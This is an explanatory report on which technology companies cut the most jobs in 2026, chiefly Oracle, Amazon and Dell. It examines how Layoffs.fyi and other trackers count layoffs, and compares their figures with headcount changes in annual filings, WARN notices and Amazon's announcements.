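# Oracle, Amazon and Dell as the largest tech job cutters of 2026

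## What was reported in September 2026

On September 2, 2026, the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal reported in *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* that technology companies worldwide had cut more jobs in the first eight months of 2026 than in all of 2025. The figures came from Layoffs.fyi's *Tech and Startup Layoff Tracker*, a public database of reported layoffs that start-up founder Roger Lee has kept since 2020. The tracker showed 123,305 jobs cut at 289 companies so far in 2026, compared with 122,606 at 278 companies in all of 2025. Oracle, Amazon and Dell had made the largest cuts on the list.

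| Company | Jobs cut in 2026, as reported on September 2 | Share of the 123,305 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | about 21,000 | 17% |
| Amazon | 17,267 | 14% |
| Dell | 11,000 | 9% |
| Meta | 10,400 | 8% |
| Microsoft | about 4,800 | 4% |

PayPal, Block and Cisco followed with roughly 4,000 or more each. Oracle, Amazon and Dell make up 40% of the total and the top five companies just over half, so the industry-wide figure depends heavily on how the tracker measured a few large employers. The lead over 2025 depends on those measurements even more, because it is about 0.5% and would disappear if Oracle's entry were 4% smaller.

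The date when layoffs in 2026 passed the previous year's total is also uncertain. In an article dated August 2, *Tech layoffs in 2026 have already surpassed last year's total* (2026), Notebookcheck put the same tracker's count above 124,000 for the first seven months of the year, higher than the figure newspapers reported a month later. Either the tracker had since lowered its count, or Notebookcheck changed the number when it updated the article in October. The milestone reached the wider press in September. The Telugu-language newspaper Andhrajyothy covered it a day after the Free Press Journal, in *8 నెలల్లోనే.. 1.23 లక్షల మంది ఔట్‌* (2026), with the same companies leading the cuts.

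Job cuts in technology did not follow the trend in the wider US economy. *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026) cites figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas showing that US employers announced 617,189 job cuts from January through October 2026, 44% fewer than in the same months of 2025. The Challenger figure covers all US industries, while Layoffs.fyi tracks one industry worldwide. Still, a general rise in US job cuts is a poor explanation for the cuts at Oracle, Amazon and Dell.

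### Oracle, Amazon and Dell

Oracle, Amazon and Dell all take part, in different roles, in the AI build-out, the construction of data centres full of the chips that AI models run on.

Oracle sells databases, business software and cloud computing, which is computing power and programs used over the internet. Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026) shows that the cloud brought in 51% of its revenue in the year to May 2026, up from 37% two years before, and that the cloud business had shifted from finished applications towards renting out raw computing infrastructure. Much of that infrastructure does not exist yet. In June 2026 Oracle reported $638 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, more than four times the figure a year earlier. *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs, SEC filing blames AI* (Stan, 2026) put its data centre spending for the fiscal year at $55.7 billion.

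Amazon is the largest online retailer in the United States and, through Amazon Web Services, the largest seller of cloud computing. Like Oracle, it builds data centres and rents out the computers in them. Notebookcheck reported that Amazon and Meta had both raised their 2026 capital expenditure forecasts into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and their chips.

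Dell Technologies' *Form 10-K* (2026) divides the company into two businesses, one that makes servers, storage and networking equipment and one that makes personal computers. The first has grown very fast because of demand for AI servers. In November 2026, Dell Technologies (2026) announced quarterly AI server revenue of $22.0 billion, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, and $132.3 billion in unfilled AI orders.

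Oracle and Amazon have to fund data centres, and cutting payroll could provide some of the money. Dell is a supplier, so it earns revenue from other companies' capital expenditure. An explanation that fits Oracle, such as cutting staff to pay for construction, can't be applied to Dell without further evidence.

The September ranking does not settle how many jobs each company cut, when those jobs ended, or to what extent AI was the reason. The records relevant to these questions measure different things, so this report uses a few terms to distinguish them.

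### Layoffs and headcount

A layoff occurs when an employer ends someone's job for business reasons. Resignations, retirements and dismissals for misconduct or poor work are not layoffs. Attrition is the steady loss of employees who leave voluntarily, whether or not the company fills their posts. An employer can therefore shrink without layoffs by not replacing people who leave.

Headcount is the number of people a company employs on a given date. Net headcount change is the headcount at the end of a period minus the headcount at its start, which equals hires minus departures for any reason.

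Take an invented firm with 1,000 employees. Over a year it lays off 100 people, another 40 resign, and it hires 60. It ends the year with 920 employees, so its headcount has fallen by 80. A journalist who asks how many jobs the firm cut could fairly hear 100, the number of layoffs, or 80, the net change. Getting from the second number to the first takes two further figures:

layoffs = fall in headcount + hires − departures other than layoffs

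For the invented firm, that is 80 + 60 − 40 = 100 layoffs. The fall in headcount understates the layoffs because the firm hired more people than it lost to resignation. A fall in headcount can also overstate layoffs, so on its own it gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for them. If the firm had laid off 30 people, lost 60 to resignation and hired 10, its headcount would also have fallen by 80.

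Oracle's 21,000 and Dell's 11,000 match falls in headcount over a fiscal year, which also depend on hiring and resignations. Hale (2026), in *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring*, reported in mid-September that Oracle was dismissing staff while still recruiting for AI and data-centre roles. If Oracle also hired many people during the fiscal year, it may have laid off more than 21,000. LexisNexis, in *Dell workforce drops 10% in fiscal 2026, filing shows*, interpreted the fall as a sign that Dell was limiting outside hiring. In that case, Dell's 11,000 may include people who resigned and were not replaced, as well as those it laid off.

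Headcount also changes when a company buys or sells a business. Dell's sale of Secureworks, a cybersecurity company, closed on February 3, 2025, in the first days of Dell's fiscal 2026. Any Secureworks staff still in Dell's headcount at the end of January would have dropped out of it without being laid off.

Most of Amazon's figure comes from its January 28, 2026 announcement of about 16,000 cuts, which NerdWallet reported in *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (2026). An announced figure is the number of jobs a company intends to cut. Unlike a net change in headcount, it excludes attrition and hiring, so it is closer to a count of layoffs, but the company may end up cutting more or fewer jobs.

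Other counts put the companies in the same order but give different numbers. The trade publication HR Dive (2026) described a June 26 analysis by Trading Platforms, a British firm that connects customers with brokers. The analysis ranked Oracle first, with 25,254 cuts, and Amazon second, with 16,600. Its figure for Oracle was about a fifth higher than the tracker's in September. The firm's analysts combined Layoffs.fyi with several other databases and press reports. These sources overlap, so some cuts may have been counted twice.

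### Fiscal years and WARN notices

A company's fiscal year is the roughly twelve-month period its accounts cover, and it may not match the calendar year. Oracle's fiscal 2026 ran from June 1, 2025, to May 31, 2026, so seven of its twelve months were in 2025. Dell's fiscal year ends on the Friday nearest January 31. Its fiscal 2026 ended on January 30, 2026, so all but the last 30 days were in 2025. A figure for "fiscal 2026" can therefore cover events that happened almost entirely in 2025.

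In mid-September, Business Standard's *Oracle begins fresh layoffs as AI infrastructure spending keeps rising* (2026) reported another round of cuts at Oracle. The fall of 21,000 does not include that round because it belongs to fiscal 2027, although the ranking and the news of the layoffs were published within two weeks of each other.

Dates for particular layoffs come mostly from WARN notices. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, a US federal law, requires many employers with 100 or more workers to give workers and state officials 60 days' warning of a large layoff or plant closure. Several states have stricter versions. A notice typically lists the employer, the site, the number of workers and the date their jobs end. For example, the December layoffs that Blake collected from these notices include 1,095 jobs at an ice cream maker's site in Bakersfield, California,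 effective December 19.

*Oracle Layoffs Barely Fund AI* (2026), a post on the blog SmarterArticles based on press accounts, reports that Oracle emailed staff early on September 14 to tell them it was their last working day. Notices of the same date covered 359 employees in Washington state and 441 in California. Their jobs formally ended from November 13, 60 days later, so for two months they were still legally Oracle employees but had no work to do there. A layoff that starts this way in December would count toward one calendar year by the date of the email and the next by the date the job ends.

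The notices cover only US layoffs large enough to require notice by law. Oracle disclosed no total for the September round, which also affected employees in India. Its US notices in 2026 up to that point covered at least 2,578 jobs, about an eighth of the 21,000. Because the two figures cover different periods, the difference between them doesn't measure layoffs outside the United States, but it does show that the notices are not a full count.

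### Annual reports, risk factors and restructuring charges

A company describes itself most fully in its Form 10-K, the annual report that companies listed in the United States file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The 10-K describes the business, gives the number of employees, and includes audited accounts and management's explanation of the results. Securities law penalises false or misleading statements in it, so it is better evidence than a press interview or a leaked memo. Companies also file a shorter report, the 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters of the fiscal year.

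The "Risk Factors" section of a 10-K warns investors of things that could harm the business. It runs to about nineteen pages at Oracle and fifteen at Dell. Companies have good reason to make the warnings broad, because shareholders may sue over a danger that management knew of and left out. A risk factor that mentions AI and job losses may therefore describe a possibility, a plan or something that has already happened, and only the exact wording shows which. Headlines tend to omit this distinction. Stan wrote in June that Oracle's filing attributed the cuts to AI, and TechSpot went further with the headline *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs, admits AI is reducing its workforce*.

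The accounts also provide evidence of layoffs in the restructuring charge, which is the cost of a reorganisation that a company records against its profits. Most of it is usually severance, the money paid to people who lose their jobs. If the invented firm pays each of its 100 laid-off workers $50,000, it records a charge of $5 million, and the 40 who resigned add nothing to it. A large charge is therefore a sign of layoffs, whereas a fall in headcount could come from attrition alone. According to TechSpot, Oracle's severance and other restructuring costs were $1.8 billion in fiscal 2026, up from $374 million the year before. The charge does not show how many people were laid off, since severance varies with salary, length of service and national law, or why management wanted to cut the jobs.

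In September 2026, The Free Press Journal closely linked the year's job cuts to the adoption of AI and automation, but also listed cost control, a correction after over-hiring in the pandemic and general reorganisation as causes. It did not estimate how many jobs were lost to each cause. It also reported that Microsoft acknowledged AI was changing how its people work but resisted the idea that its layoffs amounted to AI replacing employees.

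An AI attribution is a claim by a company or an observer that AI caused a job cut. Those made about Oracle describe different causes. Stan pointed to Oracle's adoption of AI, in which software takes over tasks and the company needs fewer people to do them. NerdWallet wrote that Oracle had laid people off to fund its AI infrastructure. That explanation would hold even if AI had taken over no tasks, because Oracle saves the same amount on salaries whether or not anyone still does the work.

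## How Layoffs.fyi and other trackers count

Roger Lee started Layoffs.fyi in March 2020 to draw attention to early pandemic layoffs and help laid-off workers find companies that were hiring. Axios' *Sign of the times* (2022) reported that recruiters used the site to look for candidates. A rough layoff count matters little to recruiters, but journalists now use the same database to measure the whole industry, and a rough count for an employer as large as Oracle can change the result.

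### What goes into the database

Lee includes a layoff if the media have reported it, the company has announced it, or it can be verified some other way. Every entry links to its source. Readers can report missing layoffs, but Lee leaves out rumours and unverified reports, and says on Layoffs.fyi that the totals are therefore probably an undercount. The database holds more than 4,400 layoff events at over 2,900 companies.

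These rules do not require the employer to confirm a number. If a company dismisses people without publishing a total, the database can include a journalist's or analyst's estimate, with a news article as the source.

Lee's statement of method does not define a technology company, and the tracker's coverage has grown. In 2022 Axios described the site as covering start-ups and technology companies that had recently gone public, which would have excluded Oracle and Amazon, both public for decades. By September 2026 the tracker covered the carmaker Lucid Motors, the telecoms equipment maker Ericsson, the Dutch chip-machinery maker ASML and the Indian food-delivery company Zomato, according to the Free Press Journal. Comparisons with the tracker's early years therefore mix changes in layoffs with changes in coverage.

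Lee does not explain how entries get their dates either, but Dell's entry suggests that Lee dates a cut by when the news came out, so jobs that disappeared during 2025 can count towards 2026. In March, Dell disclosed its fall in headcount for fiscal 2026. Keenable's *Layoffs.fyi now counts 115,430 tech workers cut across 152 companies* (2026), an automatically generated extract from the tracker's company pages, ties the entry to that filing.

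Many companies give a percentage instead of a number of jobs, or give no figure. Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker*, a page on the same site, has separate columns for employees and percentage of the workforce, so an entry can have one without the other. In Keenable's extract, 46 of 143 events, about a third, had only a percentage or no figure. That share is a rough estimate, because software made the extract and may have missed some numbers. An event without a headcount presumably adds a company to the tracker's list but no people to its total.

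eBay's October cuts show how much can turn on this. Its filing described a plan affecting about 9% of its global workforce and gave no headcount, according to EconoTimes' *October Tech Layoff Plans and Cuts Top 5,000, NDTV Profit Tally Says* (2026), but Reuters estimated about 1,100 jobs. A tracker that accepts the estimate adds 1,100 to its total, and one that waits for eBay's own number adds zero. Google is harder still to count. The Chinese technology journalist 李 (2026), in *超12万人被裁！AI“血洗”科技圈*, wrote that Google had never published a total for its cuts, which it made through rolling performance reviews, voluntary departures and reorganisations.

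### The Oracle entry, from 30,000 to 21,000

Press reports that cited Layoffs.fyi in the spring of 2026 put Oracle's cuts at nearly 30,000. By September the figure was about 21,000.

The higher number comes from analysts' estimates and press reports about the round of layoffs that Oracle carried out by email in March. InterviewPal, a website with its own layoff tracker, has inconsistent figures. Its Oracle page lists an estimated impact of 25,000 to 30,000, with one headline giving 30,000 job cuts and another 25,000. The text presents 25,000 as Oracle's announced figure and equates it with about 17% of the workforce, but Oracle had about 162,000 employees at the end of May 2025, and 17% of that is about 27,500. The page looks like a mixture of estimates from different reports, so it is weak evidence that Oracle itself announced 25,000.

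Oracle's annual report, published on June 23, gave a headcount of about 141,000 at the end of May 2026. The difference of 21,000 matches the tracker's September entry, which strongly suggests that Lee replaced the estimate with the figure from the filing.

The tracker's totals also suggest that Lee lowered the Oracle figure. On June 26, three days after the filing, Layoffs.fyi had 121,516 job cuts at 202 companies, according to 李. On September 2 it had 123,305 at 289 companies. The total rose by only 1,789, even though 87 more companies joined the list and Microsoft alone announced about 4,800 cuts, so Lee must have removed at least 3,000 jobs from existing entries. Lowering Oracle from nearly 30,000 to 21,000 would remove about 9,000. That would leave roughly 6,000 new cuts at companies other than Microsoft, which is plausible if most of them were small. Lee therefore almost certainly revised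 the Oracle entry after the June filing, and probably after June 26.

The 21,000 figure comes from a company filing, while no company document supported the 30,000 figure. But 21,000 is the net change in headcount and 30,000 was an estimate of layoffs, so both could be right. If Oracle laid off 30,000 people during the fiscal year and its headcount fell by 21,000, it hired about 9,000 more people than it lost through resignations and other departures. The filing makes 30,000 layoffs look less likely but doesn't rule them out.

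If Lee had kept the old estimate, the September total would have been about 132,000, or about 8% above the 2025 total. With the revision, it was only 699 jobs above the 2025 total, a difference of well under 1%.

Lee also revises past years' totals. The tracker's 2025 total was 124,636 cuts at 276 companies on June 26 and 122,606 at 278 companies on September 2. NerdWallet gave a third figure, 122,549 at 257 companies. The 2026 total in early September was 123,305, which is 1,331 below the June figure for 2025, so 2026 would not yet have overtaken 2025 without the downward revision.

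### Why other counts are higher

In October, several headlines put the year's technology layoffs at about 196,000, a number from TrueUp, a job-search platform with its own tracker. Gonzales (2026), in *Tech Layoffs 2026*, gave the exact figure as 196,349 people on October 23 and warned that it includes announced cuts that companies may not have completed. It also includes workers in every kind of job at technology companies, such as warehouse workers and lawyers.

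| Tracker | Period in 2026 | Jobs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs.fyi | to June 26 | 121,516 | technology companies worldwide |
| TrueUp | to June | over 153,000 | technology companies, including announced cuts |
| Trading Platforms | to mid-July | 156,975 | worldwide, compiled from other trackers and WARN notices |
| Trading Platforms | to August 8 | 163,427 | as above |
| Crunchbase | January to August | at least 94,046 | technology workers in the United States |
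| Layoffs.fyi | to September 2 | 123,305 | technology companies worldwide |
| TrueUp | to October 23 | 196,349 | technology companies, including announced cuts |

Crunchbase, a company that sells data on start-ups, has the lowest total because it leaves out workers outside the United States. The gap between TrueUp and Layoffs.fyi is harder to explain. Part of the gap in the table exists because TrueUp's October figure covers seven more weeks than the September one from Layoffs.fyi, but TrueUp's total was already more than 31,000 higher in June.

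Announced cuts cannot explain all of that difference, because Lee counts announcements too. PayPal planned in May to cut more than 4,500 jobs over two to three years, and in September Layoffs.fyi already listed PayPal at roughly 4,000 or more. TrueUp may cover more companies, accept weaker evidence or fill in more of the missing headcounts. Its June figure came from about 400 layoff events, against 202 companies in Layoffs.fyi, but one company can have several events, so these counts don't show whether TrueUp covers more companies.

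Unlike Layoffs.fyi's data, TrueUp's data did not show a rise in technology layoffs in 2026 as of late October. CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026) cited a TrueUp total of about 246,000 for 2025, twice the Layoffs.fyi figure. That is about 670 people a day, compared with about 660 a day in 2026 up to October 23. The evidence for a large increase in 2026 is thin in both trackers.

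Like Trading Platforms, RationalFX is a financial firm that compiles its layoff figures from other people's lists. Sherman (2026), in *AI blamed for one in five tech layoffs so far in 2026*, named RationalFX's sources as WARN notices, TrueUp, the news site TechCrunch and Layoffs.fyi. SocialTalent's *Four Companies, Four ‘AI Layoffs’* gave the same four for Trading Platforms. If either firm's number matches TrueUp's or Layoffs.fyi's, that is not independent confirmation, because the firm may have copied it. Trading Platforms' total for mid-July was close to TrueUp's for June, as one would expect if TrueUp supplied much of it.

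Long lists of this kind can also include departures that are not layoffs. IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025) listed 5,000 cuts at the chipmaker STMicroelectronics. The company planned to spread them over three years and expected about 2,000 to come through attrition. A strict count of 2025 layoffs would have included only some of the remaining 3,000.

In June, Trading Platforms listed 25,254 job cuts at Oracle. It listed the same number on August 8, when *Tech Layoffs 2026* (IANS, 2026) described them as cuts made since January. Trading Platforms later raised the figure to 25,754 and evidently did not switch to the 21,000 in Oracle's annual report. Its number is just above 25,000, the low end of the spring estimates, so it may be that estimate plus a few hundred jobs from a separate notice. If so, the number adds no independent evidence of how many people Oracle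 laid off.

Layofftracker.us, at the other extreme, accepts only WARN notices. Anyone can check its entries against a state record, but it has the same gaps as the notices. The 2026 notices it lists for Oracle's US subsidiary cover 1,289 jobs: 702 in California, 491 in Washington state and 96 in New York. The layoffs all took effect on June 1 or July 1, just after Oracle's fiscal year ended, so some of these people may still have been in the May headcount.

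The count of 2,578 US notices for Oracle up to mid-September is exactly twice 1,289, which suggests that it may include each notice twice. If so, the notices before the September round equal about a sixteenth of the 21,000, rather than an eighth.

### Dell, Cognizant and third place

Layoffs.fyi and Trading Platforms both rank Oracle first and Amazon second. Layoffs.fyi ranks Dell third, with 11,000 cuts, but Trading Platforms ranks Cognizant, with 15,000 cuts, above Dell.

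Cognizant is an American company that runs and maintains computer systems for other businesses, with most of its staff in India. Whether it counts as a technology company depends on the purpose of the count. Its employees write and maintain software, so a count of people losing technology work should include it. But it sells their labour more than its own products, so someone could reasonably class it with consultancies and outsourcing firms. If Cognizant is included and the 15,000 figure is accurate, Dell ranks fourth.

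Cognizant's absence from the top of the Layoffs.fyi list is harder to explain. The site's definition includes a carmaker and a food-delivery company, so it would seem to include an IT services firm. Lee may regard outsourcing as a different industry, or may not have found a 15,000 figure that met the site's standard of evidence. Cognizant may also be in the database with no headcount, which would leave it out of a ranking by jobs.

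The way Trading Platforms classifies companies also makes rankings by industry unreliable, though it does not affect the overall total. IANS reported that the firm attributed 13,308 of the cuts in its August total to enterprise software, meaning programs that businesses buy, and that Cisco had the largest share with 4,000. Oracle's 25,254 cuts exceed the total for that category, so the firm must have put Oracle, which sells databases and business software, under another heading, while counting Cisco, best known for network equipment, as a software company.

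Dell's position is also weak because Meta was only 600 cuts behind it in September, with 10,400. If the tracker had excluded falls in headcount and counted only layoffs that a company announced or the press reported, Dell's 11,000 cuts would have needed other evidence to stay on the list.

### The ranking since September

The September 2 ranking appears to be the latest from Layoffs.fyi that any news outlet has published with figures for each company. The site updates continuously, so the totals have changed since then. Readers can use later reports to judge whether the order is likely to have changed too.

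Oracle's lead has probably grown. The Free Press Journal mentioned reports that Oracle laid off about 3,000 people in India in September, in addition to the US notices that month. The 21,000 figure does not include these cuts, so Lee could add them without counting anyone twice.

In October, Amazon confirmed cuts in two parts of its business but gave no totals. EconoTimes reported that Reuters put them at fewer than 1,000 in the stores division and no more than 250 in devices and services. Including all of these would bring Amazon's total to about 18,500, still well behind Oracle and far ahead of Dell.

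No other company in the October reports came near the top three. Netflix planned to cut about 1,000 jobs, eBay about 1,100 and the marketing-software company HubSpot nearly 660. The Indian business outlet NDTV Profit estimated just over 5,000 cuts across the whole technology industry that month. October therefore gives no reason to think that a new company displaced Dell, though 600 more cuts at Meta would have brought its total up to Dell's.

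The ranking is less certain for November. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counted 75,321 job cuts announced by US-based employers in all industries, up from 43,994 in October and 6% more than in November 2025. The planned cuts were concentrated in areas including technology, consumer products and health care. A newcomer would have needed more than 11,000 cuts to take third place and more than 17,267 to take second, so Oracle and Amazon very probably still lead, and Dell is probably still third.

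## What the annual filings of Oracle and Dell show

The tracker's figures for Oracle and Dell match the drops in headcount that the companies report in their 10-Ks. The filings also show which Oracle functions shrank most and how long Dell's headcount has been falling.

### Oracle's headcount by function and country

Oracle had about 141,000 full-time employees on May 31, 2026, 13% fewer than the 162,000 it reported for the same date in 2025. Both filings divide the total by line of business and by location. Oracle gives these figures in thousands, so each could be off by up to 500 people. The last column of the table shows the smallest and largest percentage falls that this rounding allows.

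| Full-time employees, in thousands | May 31, 2025 | May 31, 2026 | Change | Fall | Fall, allowing for rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and software | 29 | 26 | −3 | 10% | 7–14% |
| Services | 37 | 34 | −3 | 8% | 5–11% |
| Sales and marketing | 31 | 25 | −6 | 19% | 16–22% |
| Research and development | 50 | 43 | −7 | 14% | 12–16% |
| Hardware | 3 | 2 | −1 | 33% | 0–57% |
| General and administrative | 12 | 11 | −1 | 8% | 0–16% |
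| **Total** | **162** | **141** | **−21** | **13%** | **12–14%** |
| United States | 58 | 49 | −9 | 16% | 14–17% |
| Other countries | 104 | 92 | −12 | 12% | 11–12% |

Sales and marketing shrank by about 6,000 people, or 19%, the steepest percentage fall of any large function. That ranking holds despite rounding in the figures, because sales and marketing fell by at least 16.4% and research and development by at most 15.8%. Research and development lost the most people, about 7,000, but this ranking is less certain because the true fall could be anywhere from 6,000 to 8,000 there and from 5,000 to 7,000 in sales and marketing. Together the two functions employed half of Oracle's staff in May 2025 and account for 62% of the decline.

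Hardware seems to have shrunk by a third, but the group is so small that rounding could account for almost all of the drop. Oracle would have published the same figures if hardware had gone from 2,501 employees to 2,499.

The cloud and software row may not be exactly comparable between filings. In the 2025 filing Oracle called it "cloud services and license support operations". Probably only the name changed, since Oracle also renamed the whole business from "cloud and license" to "cloud and software", but some teams may have moved at the same time. The row also includes people who support traditional software, so its fall doesn't show that Oracle had fewer people running its cloud. Transfers also affect the other rows, since a developer who moves to a services job lowers one figure and raises another without leaving the company.

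Headcount fell faster in the United States than abroad, even after allowing for rounding. US staff made up 36% of the workforce in May 2025 but accounted for 43% of the decline.

The US figure also allows a fairer comparison with WARN notices. Oracle's US headcount fell by 9,000, while its 2026 notices from before September list 1,289 jobs, about a seventh as many. Even if all of those people had left the headcount by May 31, the other 7,700 or so of the decline would have other causes. These could include layoffs that Oracle gave notice of in 2025, layoffs too small to require a notice, and resignations it did not replace.

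Oracle's average employee tenure was about eight years in both filings, and the share of employees with ten or more years of service rose only from 30% to 31%. When a company stops hiring, everyone who stays gains a year of service each year, so average tenure rises unless many long-serving employees leave. Oracle's figures would fit a company that kept hiring or one that laid off many long-serving employees, but they are weak evidence for either because average tenure could have risen by most of a year without changing the rounded figure.

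### Dell's third year of decline

Dell filed its 10-K for fiscal 2026 on March 16, 2026, according to CRN's *Dell Has Reduced Its Workforce By 27 Percent*. The company had about 97,000 employees when the fiscal year ended on January 30, 2026, down about 11,000, or 10%, from the roughly 108,000 it had reported for the end of the previous fiscal year, January 31, 2025.

Dell also rounds to the nearest thousand, so the true fall could be between 10,000 and 12,000. If it was smaller than Meta's 10,400, Dell would have come fourth in the September ranking.

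Dell's workforce was already shrinking in earlier years. Fox Business' *Dell workforce shrinks by 10% for third consecutive year* gives 133,000 employees for 2023, and Dell Technologies (2024) reported about 120,000 as of February 2, 2024.

| End of Dell's fiscal year | Employees | Change from the year before | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 3, 2023 | 133,000 | | |
| February 2, 2024 | 120,000 | −13,000 | −10% |
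| January 31, 2025 | 108,000 | −12,000 | −10% |
| January 30, 2026 | 97,000 | −11,000 | −10% |

Dell's workforce shrank by 36,000 people, or 27%, in three years. The latest annual decline, which put Dell third in a ranking of 2026 layoffs, was the smallest of the three. By the same method, Dell would have entered the 2025 list with 12,000 cuts and the 2024 list with 13,000. If Lee did not include those 12,000 in the Layoffs.fyi total for 2025, he counted the two years differently, and that difference accounts for all of 2026's lead of 699 jobs over 2025.

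Dell's headcount has fallen at the same pace for three years, since early 2023, so anything that first happened in 2026 is a poor explanation for the whole decline. Weak sales don't explain it either, because revenue grew by 8% in fiscal 2025 and by 19% in fiscal 2026, while headcount fell by a tenth in each year.

Dell attributes the fall to measures it took. For fiscal 2026 it lists employee reorganisations, limits on external hiring, and "other actions" to align its investments with its priorities. It describes these as part of cost management and a wider effort to modernise the business. The filings for the two previous years list the same measures in nearly the same words. None of the three filings gives the number of jobs each measure removed.

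Attrition could account for much of the fall in headcount, since Dell limited external hiring. If 8% of its employees had resigned or retired during the year and Dell had replaced none of them, headcount would have fallen by more than 8,000 without any layoffs. The 8% is an illustration, because Dell does not report how many people left voluntarily.

But Reuters reported $569 million in severance payments for the year, which suggests substantial layoffs as well. Fox 10 Phoenix's *More tech layoffs* was more careful than most coverage and listed both the number of people laid off and the roles Dell had cut as unknown.

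The fall in a company's headcount can differ widely from the layoffs it announces, as Dell's did in fiscal 2024. Early that year Dell told employees that reorganisations and other actions would reduce its workforce by about 5%, or roughly 6,650 people. Its headcount fell by 13,000 over the year, about twice as many. Further layoffs, unfilled vacancies or both must account for the rest.

The sale of Secureworks probably accounts for part of the 11,000 drop in headcount in fiscal 2026, because the headcount at the start of the year very likely included Secureworks staff. In its 2024 filing, Dell said that its diversity statistics excluded them, but it did not say this about total headcount. Dell does not say how many employees left with the business.

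Dell, unlike Oracle, does not break its headcount down by function, but its spending gives some indication of where it cut jobs. Selling, general and administrative expenses fell by 4% in fiscal 2026, which Dell attributed mainly to having fewer employees. Research and development expenses, which are mostly staff costs, rose by 3%. Dell therefore probably reduced its sales and office staff more than its engineers, although higher pay per engineer could hide some job cuts. At Oracle, research and development staff shrank slightly faster than the workforce as a whole.

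### Further cuts at Dell in 2026

In its March filing, Dell said it expected to continue reorganising and limiting hiring in fiscal 2027, and its accounts suggest that it did. Dell Technologies (2026) recorded $227 million in severance charges in the quarter that ended on May 1, 2026, up from $130 million a year earlier. Dell records a severance cost once employees will probably be entitled to the money and it can estimate the amount, so the charge covers both people who had lost their jobs and people Dell expected to lay off soon.

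The quarterly report also roughly shows where these cuts fell. Sales and administrative staff accounted for $106 million of the severance charge, up from $67 million a year earlier, and research and development for $40 million, up from $33 million. The largest increase, from $30 million to $81 million, was in cost of revenue, which covers the people who make, deliver and support what Dell sells. Dell therefore seems to have cut more of these workers in the spring of 2026 than a year earlier, unless those laid off received larger payments.

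Chowdhury (2026), in *Dell SEC filing signals more workforce cuts as severance costs climb*, cites an X user who wrote that Dell had spent $227 million on severance and set aside another $242 million. The two amounts overlap. Dell began the quarter owing $136 million in severance, added the $227 million charge, and paid or otherwise settled $121 million, which left $242 million unpaid. At least $106 million of the new charge was therefore still in the unpaid balance, so adding the two figures would count that money twice.

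Chowdhury also wrote that Dell had eliminated about 11,000 positions "earlier in the fiscal year". That figure is the net fall in headcount from the previous fiscal year and includes people who resigned. She noted that, by June 10, Dell had not publicly detailed any new plan to reduce its workforce. Dell did not give a number of jobs in its quarterly report, so the spring cuts cannot be added to the 11,000.

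### Did Oracle lay off 21,000 people?

The 10-K figures are better than any tracker's for measuring how many full-time jobs a company lost over a year. They come from the employer, cover every country, and Oracle and Dell publish them every year for nearly the same date. They also reflect small rounds of layoffs and unfilled vacancies that never appear in a WARN notice or a news report. The best available estimate is that Oracle had 21,000 fewer full-time jobs in May 2026 than a year before, give or take a thousand. This leaves out part-time employees and people who work for Oracle through contractors.

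The headline "Oracle laid off 21,000" would be exactly right only if Oracle had hired as many people as left for reasons other than a layoff, such as resignation or retirement.

Oracle evidently hired from outside during fiscal 2026. According to its annual filing, it filled 20% of its open non-entry-level positions with existing employees that year, down from 29% in fiscal 2025. Some of the other 80% may have stayed vacant, but outsiders presumably took many of them. Oracle also warns investors in the filing that its periodic restructurings can be disruptive and that it may be unable to hire enough qualified people, as one would expect from a company that dismisses and recruits at the same time.

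The table shows how much the answer depends on the missing numbers. Oracle employed an average of about 151,500 people over the year, based on the midpoint of the two counts. Departures other than layoffs would total about 7,600 people at a rate of 5% and about 15,200 at 10%. Both rates and all three hiring figures are invented.

| People hired during the year | Layoffs if 7,600 left for other reasons | Layoffs if 15,200 left for other reasons |
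|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 18,400 | 10,800 |
| 10,000 | 23,400 | 15,800 |
| 15,000 | 28,400 | 20,800 |

Every cell in the table is consistent with a headcount fall of 21,000. The low numbers are harder to reconcile with the nearly fivefold rise in Oracle's restructuring costs, but the headcount figures alone don't rule them out.

Two counts a year apart also don't show when people left. Clayton Magouyrk and Michael Sicilia replaced Safra Catz at the head of Oracle in September 2025, the fourth month of the fiscal year. The counts would be the same whether most of the decline came before that change or all of it came after. Oracle's headcount could have grown for months before falling by more than 21,000.

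The reasons are also hard to infer from the numbers, because Oracle's 10-K gives the workforce figures without explanation and mentions AI in another part of the filing. The steep falls in sales and research and development headcount may reflect AI tools, which can draft sales material and write code. They may also reflect Oracle's move from finished applications towards renting out computing power, which could reduce its need for salespeople and application developers even if AI tools had replaced none of their work.

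## What Amazon announced

In two messages to employees, which it also posted on its website, Amazon stated how many jobs it intended to cut. Beth Galetti, the senior vice president in charge of human resources, signed both. Oracle and Dell instead gave their headcounts in annual reports, so readers had to calculate the decrease themselves.

### The October 2025 and January 2026 messages

Galetti announced about 14,000 job cuts on October 28, 2025, according to Human Resources Online's *Amazon plans up to 14,000 corporate job cuts to stay lean*. All were corporate jobs, such as engineering and management, rather than jobs in Amazon's warehouses, delivery network or shops. Retail Dive reported that employees who could not find another job at Amazon, or did not want to look for one, would receive severance pay and other help with leaving. The day before the announcement, Reuters cited anonymous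 sources who expected up to 30,000 corporate cuts. Amazon declined to comment on the higher number to Retail Dive.

On January 28, 2026, Galetti announced a second round of about 16,000 job cuts in a message that Amazon (2026) published the same day. Most affected employees in the United States had 90 days to look for another job at the company, while the period elsewhere depended on local rules. Those who found nothing, or chose not to look, would receive severance pay, help finding work elsewhere and, where it applied, health insurance.

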